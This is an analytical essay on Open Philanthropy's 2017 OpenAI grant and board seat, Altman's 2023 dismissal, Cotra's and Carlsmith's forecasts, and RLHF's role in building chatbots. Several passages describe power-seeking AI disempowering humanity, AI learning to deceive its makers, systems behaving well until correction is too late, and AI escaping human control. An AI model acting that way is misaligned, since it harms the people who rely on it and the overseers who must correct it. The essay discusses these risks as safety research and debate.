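A commenter who blogs as Aceso Under Glass objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's endorsement. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice anyway, and charged for the seat only so that it could turn other organisations away. Hoffman accepted that most of this was probably true, but thought that giving money and getting a seat still looked like a trade. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's billion was only a pledge, and that it might have much less in the bank. Hoffman answered that, if so, the grant would substantially enlarge an organisation that was making the danger worse.

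Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", but its published reasoning did not discuss the chance that the money would bring dangerous AI closer. It is fair to criticize this omission even by the standards of 2017, since Hoffman made the point within weeks.

### How much the money mattered

The commenter was right about the bank balance. OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. With either figure, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a little over a fifth of the total, about seven times the 3% people were quoting. OpenAI's nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026),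 so $10 million of the grant covered about a fifth of that year's costs. That $10 million also exceeded OpenAI's $7.9 million cloud computing bill for 2017.

The grant turned out to be well timed for OpenAI. In late 2017, Musk held back his donations during a quarrel over who would control a planned for-profit company, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. In court in 2026, Altman recalled running OpenAI "on a shoestring". The Verge's notes on the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, and list Good Ventures among the major donors.

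A large share of the budget doesn't prove a large effect, because OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere. One EA Forum commenter, who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. In this account, it would probably have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its other donors would have given more. The commenter also said Altman had been relaxed about the offer and would not have minded a refusal.

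Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing the breakthrough that brings in big investors. With these invented numbers, the roughly $105 million that OpenAI had from other donors would buy a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million would raise that to 74%. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of a different AI research company, thought this was a bad analogy because investors will also pay for a good story and smaller milestones.

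A rough upper limit on how much the grant sped up OpenAI is about seven months, which is how long $30 million would have lasted at its 2018 rate of spending. If nobody had replaced the money, OpenAI might have been that far behind when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. But OpenAI had other rich supporters and could have spent less, so the grant probably sped it up by weeks or a few months at most.

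The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. An EA Forum commenter who defended the grant guessed that people with EA motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, and that the money had a tiny effect by comparison. The commenter didn't think the grant was the reason most of those people were there, and Christiano and Dario Amodei had joined before it. A critic on LessWrong had the impression from conferences and job boards that the relationship did lead people to join OpenAI. Another LessWrong writer suggested that OpenAI also benefited because a community that might have denounced it loudly mostly kept quiet.

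Nobody has measured any of this. Eleven months after the grant, OpenAI (2018) welcomed new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a longtime supporter of MIRI. Ben Hoffman's theory would predict Tallinn's donation, but Tallinn may have had his own reasons for giving.

### What became of the seat

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, early analysis of policy problems, and high-quality basic research. His formal influence was greatest in February 2018, when Musk left and the only other directors were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

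A year later, when the board had eight members, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing and wanted to offer its staff "startup-like equity". The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

Open Philanthropy had planned to review the partnership informally every year and in more depth after three years, asking whether it had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Years later, someone asked much the same question on the EA Forum, and nobody who answered could point to a published review. One reply said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another reported second-hand that an Open Philanthropy researcher knew of positive changes but couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality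 agreement. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

There is one small sign that the board seat gave Karnofsky a limited view of OpenAI. In 2022, after leaving the board, he said he didn't know whether the company used agreements that forbid people to criticise it, and he hadn't signed one himself. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such agreements.

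According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy thus lost its seat because of the family tie it had disclosed in 2017. Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September (OpenAI, 2021). Loeber speculates that Karnofsky recommended her, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have kept any formal right to a seat. The other director with EA ties was Tasha McCauley, who had joined by March 2019 and later became a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

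### Karnofsky's defence and the promise of 20%

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before the board crisis of 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said the merits of the grant were a separate question from OpenAI's overall effect, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

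Comparing OpenAI with a less careful company is a better defence of founding OpenAI than of funding it, because OpenAI would have existed without the grant. The case for the grant therefore depends on Karnofsky's influence on OpenAI's decisions, and most of the evidence about that is private. Karnofsky has also disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

In July 2023 one defender of the grant concluded on the EA Forum that it had "paid off prima facie". OpenAI had just announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

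The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and that total was growing very fast. Another commenter pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate for four years, it would be about 300 times larger, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of it. Even if the total only doubled each year, the share would fall to just over 1%.

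OpenAI doesn't appear to have kept even this promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. The team's two heads, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and said that other groups would continue the work. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it will reach the total, but according to Fortune it never made clear how it would calculate the 20%.

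The 20% promise can't be credited to the grant. Even if OpenAI had kept it, the defender would need some reason to connect the two. Open Philanthropy's three years of funding had ended long before the promise, and Karnofsky had been off the board for almost two years. Sutskever, who helped lead the team, was a founder of OpenAI and didn't owe his position to Open Philanthropy.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

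By the autumn of 2023, departures had reduced the board to Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. The New York Times story *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) reports that they had been fighting for more than a year, partly over whom to appoint to the empty seats. It also describes an earlier attempt to push Altman out, in 2021, by a senior scientist who then left to form Anthropic. The description fits Dario Amodei. If he was the scientist, the board had to judge a quarrel between OpenAI's chief executive and Karnofsky's brother-in-law while Karnofsky was a member.

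On November 17, 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no details. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes before the public, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Sutskever changed sides. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a board seat.

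The two directors with EA ties couldn't have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and the board didn't present the removal as a dispute over safety. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and misled them about several things, including OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the removal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

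The board had all the formal power it needed, because the nonprofit controlled the company and every investor and employee had signed an agreement that the mission came before their returns. But the employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and they would have lost a great deal if it had collapsed. They held that equity because of the company OpenAI had set up in 2019, when Karnofsky was on the board. The directors needed the support of the staff or the investors, but they had prepared nobody and wouldn't explain their decision.

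One LessWrong writer later argued that the grant was so obviously bad from the start that it should count against everyone who made it. The money could have paid for an organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade, or for several years of Super Bowl advertisements about AI safety. A commenter replied that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave him a substantial chance of staying out, so nobody could have called the seat obviously worthless in advance. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the grant was obviously bad, but it does little to answer others in the same discussion, who complained that Open Philanthropy and its allies had failed to keep such a valuable position. At the start of 2023, people concerned about AI safety held a large share of the board's seats, and a year later they held almost none.

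People who worry about AI are still trying to influence OpenAI from its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says the nonprofit can halt a model's release under the restructuring completed in October 2025. Employees would probably be less likely to revolt over a delayed model than over a dismissed chief executive, but nobody will know until the board delays one against the company's wishes.

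In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) now puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years. He also writes that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He was trying to withhold the endorsement that Ben Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy had sold in 2017, and he asked others to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

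## The forecasts that guided Open Philanthropy's money, 2016 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI depended partly on a guess about when transformative AI would arrive. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, and the organisation used that estimate while its researchers looked for a better one. Two of their reports became the best-known statements of what people there believed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated when transformative AI would arrive, and Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report estimated how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster.

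The date mattered because it affected which grants made sense. In Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy mainly needed to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten or twenty years. If it could, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI relative to other causes, and could direct the money to companies and researchers already in the field. If it could not plausibly arrive within thirty years, working with high-school students and backing slow political projects would make more sense.

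### From the brain to a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a single model that would be transformative if copied and used everywhere. She defined "transformative" as making the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. She treated computing power as the main obstacle and used the human brain to estimate how much was needed.

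The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on a signal about once a second. Carlsmith had earlier estimated that a computer would need one to ten operations (single additions or multiplications) to imitate each signal, which gives a central estimate of about 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Cotra raised this tenfold, to 10^16, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes, though a model could transform the economy without doing everything a brain does.

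That is the cost of running the model, and training it costs far more. At the ratio typical of neural networks in 2020, a model of this size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models need more examples to learn from, and the trends Cotra relied on suggest about 10^13 examples for this one. The cost of training is then

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples, or roughly 10^16 × H × 10^13.

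H is the effective horizon, Cotra's term for how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It might be a second for guessing the next word in a sentence, and months or years for learning to run a research project. Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty, so she split the calculation into short, medium and long horizons. She then added three cruder comparisons, based on the computation in a human lifetime, in all of evolution, and in a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She weighted each of these six "anchors" by her probability that it was the right guide to the least computation that could train such a model.

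The table gives her weights and the central costs from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the report. The last column is a rough calculation from her central assumptions.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable around |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 20% | 2037 |
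| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10^37 | 15% | 2054 |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | after 2100 |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – |

The medium horizon shows where the dates come from. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 operations and $1 million to train. At that price per operation, training the medium-horizon model would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. By 2045 each would have halved about ten times, reducing the cost to about $290 billion. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach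 $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. That ceiling would be around $440 billion in 2045, so somebody could afford to train the model shortly before then.

Because these trends compound, a large uncertainty about cost produces only a modest uncertainty about dates. The long-horizon model needs 100,000 times as much computation as the short-horizon one but becomes affordable only seventeen years later. Cotra's full model, which spread each anchor over a wide range of costs, gave somewhat later dates than the rough ones in the table. It put the chance of affordable training at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 for transformative AI itself. She thought a reasonable person could put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

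Two years later, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now used a lower threshold for what counted as transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in 2021 because he thought brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one reveals little about the other. Karnofsky had already explained in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he valued the method for setting limits on the date. That is a sensible way to use it, since training one giant model is a brute-force route and somebody might find one that needs less computation. But if 2050 was an upper limit, the best guess should have been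 well before it, and Cotra wrote in 2022 that 2050 had been close to her overall view in 2020.

The framework could also produce very different answers. One admirer of *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to a proper climate model and thought all discussion of timelines should start from it, though with much lower costs than Cotra's. Another reader put his own judgements into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. So the framework helped people see where they disagreed, but the choice between 2030 and 2050 still depended on judgement.

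### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help them. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied:

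0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The table shows what happens to that 5% when one premise moves by ten percentage points and the others stay where they are.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
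| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

A single change of this size makes little difference, but several in the same direction compound quickly. Raising the first five premises by ten points each gives a total of 12%, and lowering them by ten gives just under 2%. Moving each of the five halfway to certainty gives nearly 29%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates produced totals of roughly 1% to 40%, and he asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

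He based his estimates for the middle premises mostly on the expectation that people would notice trouble and respond. He expected testing to reveal many faults before anyone released a system, and smaller accidents to provoke regulation. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, would still be far short of the end of human control. But he doubted that countries would coordinate well and expected the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest. He also warned that his judgement might have been distorted because most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

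Yudkowsky considers the report a blatant case of the "multiple stage fallacy", which means making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. His standard example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his odds at the sixth should be much better than even. People are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. Six steps at 60% each come to 5%, while six at 90% come to 53%. The event may also happen without one of the steps.

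Carlsmith had discussed all three problems in the report. He accepted that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence, since he had deliberately made the versions agree. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. But Shah used the same six steps, so the same bias could have affected both estimates. The forecaster Eli Lifland complained in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report asks what would have to go wrong, rather than what would have to go right for the world to be safe. People may give lower estimates of the risk when asked the question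 Carlsmith's way.

The word "blatant" still seems unfair, because Carlsmith conditioned each step on the earlier ones and explained how that changed his estimates. The six premises also didn't commit him to a low answer, and by May 2022 he had raised his total to over 10%. The 5% figure is a problem because it was one point in a range from 1% to 40%, and a funder would act very differently at 1% than at 40%.

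### Yudkowsky's charge and the replies

In his December 2025 challenge, Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy, and EA more widely, had wrongly expected AGI to be distant and probably survivable. He said that these beliefs controlled the funding, and that the people who held them promoted them at the expense of views he considered saner. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money.

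He was not impressed that the organisation tolerated dissent or invited dissenters to parties. He wanted evidence that anyone who expected AGI within thirty years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind their view. He also gave the organisation no credit for conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that his analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

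Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy settled on the opinions that would draw the least contempt from people whose respect it wanted. He accepted only evidence from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because he thought that holding short timelines proved nothing once ChatGPT had made them respectable.

Toby Ord replied to Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford's timelines. In 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, to draw curves showing when they expected AGI, without seeing one another's. Bostrom didn't take part. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five were at most seventeen years away, and only two were more than thirty. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about timelines. It does little to answer him on the danger, since Ord's own published estimate of the risk from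 AI was 10%, which Yudkowsky also considers much too low. The institute also did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants.

MacAskill admitted that his own timelines in 2017 had been wrong, but he remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy expecting AGI in ten to twenty years. He also had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than Cotra's report forecast, although the report supposedly represented their views. He was speaking from memory, though, and named no grant that depended on these shorter timelines.

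Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, thought Yudkowsky was overstating the difference but was right about its direction. He saw the reports as honest attempts to work out the truth in public, where other people could argue with each step, and he was glad that anybody was doing it. Yudkowsky agreed that the authors were earnest but said this didn't excuse them. He thought they had underestimated how hard it is to form beliefs about AI that don't depend on what funders and friends want to hear.

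Carlsmith went above 10% in May 2022, and Cotra moved to a median of 2040 that August. Both of Yudkowsky's examples had therefore crossed his thresholds before ChatGPT came out, when by his theory they had little social reason to. They were changing their minds because of what AI could do, though late by his standards. This may be the best reply to Yudkowsky, but nobody in the thread raised it.

### Where the money went

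Cotra's report carried a notice that it was a work in progress and not Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and Carlsmith wrote in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that his views were personal. Open Philanthropy still used Cotra's numbers. Its *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains that a working timeline helped the organisation choose between causes, and quotes her estimates for 2050 and 2100. Karnofsky called her method the biggest influence on his own timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgement. He also wrote a summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*. So Yudkowsky is right that Open Philanthropy's leaders promoted the report.

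The chance that transformative AI would arrive early probably decided the grants, rather than the median forecast. Cotra told Filan that the working assumption, before and after her report, was at least a 10% chance by 2036. The OpenAI grant fits this, since an organisation planning for 2050 would have had little reason to pay $30 million for a board seat in 2017.

The grants to MIRI also count against the idea that these beliefs shut it out. Open Philanthropy first recommended $500,000 in 2016, then $3.75 million in 2017, about $2.7 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in April 2020, with another donor providing part of the last sum. The total, nearly $15 million, was about half of what OpenAI got. A committee that Open Philanthropy had formed to decide on support for EA organisations set the last two amounts before Cotra had finished her draft. The grants don't meet Yudkowsky's test,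 because funding dissenters doesn't let them make the decisions, but the organisation with the gloomiest views in the field did receive more and more money over those four years.

The forecasts' effect on MIRI's funding after 2020 is harder to determine. That December, MIRI announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, which would make any funder hesitate. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI more than $15 million in cryptocurrency, so it also needed Open Philanthropy's money less.

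Yudkowsky's charge is stronger when applied to total spending. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of Cotra's report, put Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had granted about $330 million for AI safety, less than 2% of that. People who thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2034, and could easily kill everyone, would surely have tried to spend faster. A shortage of good projects explains some of the caution, but a funder in a hurry would also have worked harder to create them.

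In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays that might shift its staff's estimates of when AGI would come or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Most of the six winning essays, announced in September, gave reasons to worry less. One argued that interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years, since people who expect to be either very rich or dead soon save less, which raises interest rates. Another estimated the chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their makers during training at under 1%.

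Readers complained that Open Philanthropy appeared to be losing interest just as the danger became urgent. A staff member replied that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their own views, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges, and that the entries hadn't changed those views much. The contest came after ChatGPT, so it falls outside Yudkowsky's test, and there is no sign that it affected any grants. But outsiders infer what a funder takes seriously from the prizes it awards, and these encouraged complacency.

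Yudkowsky doesn't claim that better forecasts would have saved the situation. He wrote in the same thread that humanity's prospects had started at "Dead" and stayed there through everything MIRI or Open Philanthropy tried. If so, the forecasting errors made no important difference. They matter much more if earlier funding could have lowered the risk, as most of the people he was criticising believe.

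### The forecasts and six years of progress

Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, defended Cotra, arguing that her critics had forgotten what she was predicting. Her report is about AI that would raise economic growth to 20% or 30% a year, which would double the world economy within four years. Barnett still considers about 2050 a reasonable median forecast for such AI, and his own median is around 2045. Another commenter, titotal, argued more broadly that neither AGI nor the predicted catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can call those forecasts bad.

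Barnett is right that nothing has falsified the forecast. Growth is nowhere near 20%, and only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Slow adoption isn't strong evidence in Cotra's favour, though, because her definition concerns how fast the economy would grow if people used the AI wherever it was profitable. Growth may also be the wrong measure for a safety funder, because an AI system could escape human control, or a company could lock in a dangerous design, years before AI's effect appeared in GDP. So even if Barnett's defence succeeds, it makes the forecast less useful for deciding when to spend money on safety.

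Most people who follow AI closely now expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did. When Alexander returned to her report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), he gave her great credit for predicting the AI boom and for seeing that models would keep improving as they grew, but he thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. He wrote that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

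In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders usually guessed too high. On Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending, the largest training run of 2026 could have used about 7 × 10^26. These models became very capable with less computation than she expected companies to be able to buy, which helps show where the forecast went wrong.

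The difference came from algorithms, which Kaplan says have dominated capability growth in recent years. Cotra's rate of improvement would make algorithms about five times more efficient over six years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold every year. If that rate had held since 2020, the total gain would be more than 45,000-fold. 10^26 operations today would then be equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 in 2020, which is hundreds of times the lifetime anchor and within a factor of about twenty of the short-horizon one. At Cotra's rate, the same models would fall well short of both. Nobody knows whether the sixfold rate held throughout or applies to every kind of task, but even a much lower rate would bring her dates forward by years.

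Carlsmith's argument also now implies a higher risk, even for a reader who keeps his views on how hard it is to make AI safe. Companies compete to sell models that plan and act, and those models have solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. A reader who therefore treats his first two premises as certain, and keeps his probabilities for the other four, gets 10% instead of 5%.

Cotra could not have known in 2020 how fast algorithms would improve. The main study available to her had found that the computation needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every sixteen months. She assumed a halving time of two or three years instead, because researchers had worked directly on that benchmark and she expected slower progress on the broader problem. The adjustment was sensible, but it moved her estimate further from the actual rate. If she had kept the sixteen months,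 the medium-horizon model in the table would have become affordable around 2039 instead of 2044. That forecast would still have been much too cautious about algorithms, but it would have given Open Philanthropy a reason to hurry.

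## Safety research that made AI systems more capable, 2017 to 2023

Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, did safety research at OpenAI that also made AI more useful. They helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was for general costs, so it helped pay for the early work.

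Many safety researchers aimed to advance alignment faster than capabilities. They assumed that AI would keep improving whatever they did, and they wanted methods of controlling it to be ready before it became dangerous. By this reasoning, a project that brings dangerous AI a month closer is worth doing if it brings a way of controlling it two months closer. But nobody can measure either effect, so a researcher who wants to do a project can usually justify it by imagining a future in which it helps.

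Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the plan backfired. He thinks the plan was only a background idea at MIRI and became central as EA, which tends to justify work by its consequences, spread through the field. In his view, "alignment research" then gave the three leading AI companies much of what they needed to build chatbots.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge, but no particular tendency to follow instructions. When OpenAI asked GPT-3, its 2020 model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced more requests of the same kind.

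One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF relies on people's judgements instead. They look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

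1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring answer, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then writes many new answers, and the reward model scores them in place of human judges, who could not read so many. Training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly.

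A reward model's scores are only guesses at what people would think of an answer. If engineers train a language model too hard to maximize those scores, it starts to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. So they usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the original model.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Christiano expected RLHF to fail eventually. People can't reliably judge the work of a system much more capable than they are, and such a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He hoped to fix this with methods that help the human judge. In his own scheme, iterated amplification, a person with several AI assistants breaks a hard question into easier ones. In debate, which his colleague Geoffrey Irving favoured, two AIs argue against each other and a person decides which one won.

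All these schemes need a model that can learn from a limited supply of expensive human judgements. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He set out to show that it could work. He considered using computer-generated feedback for the first test, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

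Christiano wanted to move on to language models immediately, but a prototype in mid-2017 was too weak to be worth scaling up. Irving took up the problem with a bigger team and finished a first version in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then began applying it to products, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. By then Christiano had left OpenAI to return to theory, at the start of 2021.

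OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people it hired to compare answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at using its knowledge to do what people asked, though it had no more knowledge than the larger one. Any company that wanted to sell a language model had a strong reason to pay attention to this result.

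ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It combined a stronger underlying model with RLHF and a free chat window, and attracted users faster than any previous consumer product.

### Ngo's account of the three companies

Ngo saw only part of what he describes. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020, joined OpenAI in 2021, after it had released GPT-3, and never worked at Anthropic. For events at OpenAI before he joined, he draws on two books based on interviews, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, and on what colleagues told him.

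According to Ngo, Amodei pushed for larger language models partly because he thought they would help alignment research. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to "have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving told Mallaby that his team had struggled to make language models obey instructions and decided to make the models stronger. Amodei then led the effort to scale up GPT-3's training to 10,000 processors. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

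Christiano's part in this is less clear. Mallaby lists him with Amodei and Irving as a supporter of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Ngo also had to withdraw his claim that Amodei wouldn't hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as they grow. A reader had pointed to evidence that OpenAI kept the paper back for about six months.

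Ngo was at OpenAI during WebGPT, a 2021 project that let a GPT model browse the internet. He remembers John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join the project. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling them at the time that it was a bad reason to join. Ngo has second-hand accounts linking WebGPT to ChatGPT. He understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone who was on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

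Ngo's memories of DeepMind are from before it took language models seriously. Around 2018, the few people there who thought much about AGI expected it to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds. Mallaby reports that Irving changed this when he arrived from OpenAI and warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis had doubted that RLHF would work, but Ngo, who had left before Sparrow, quotes him as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

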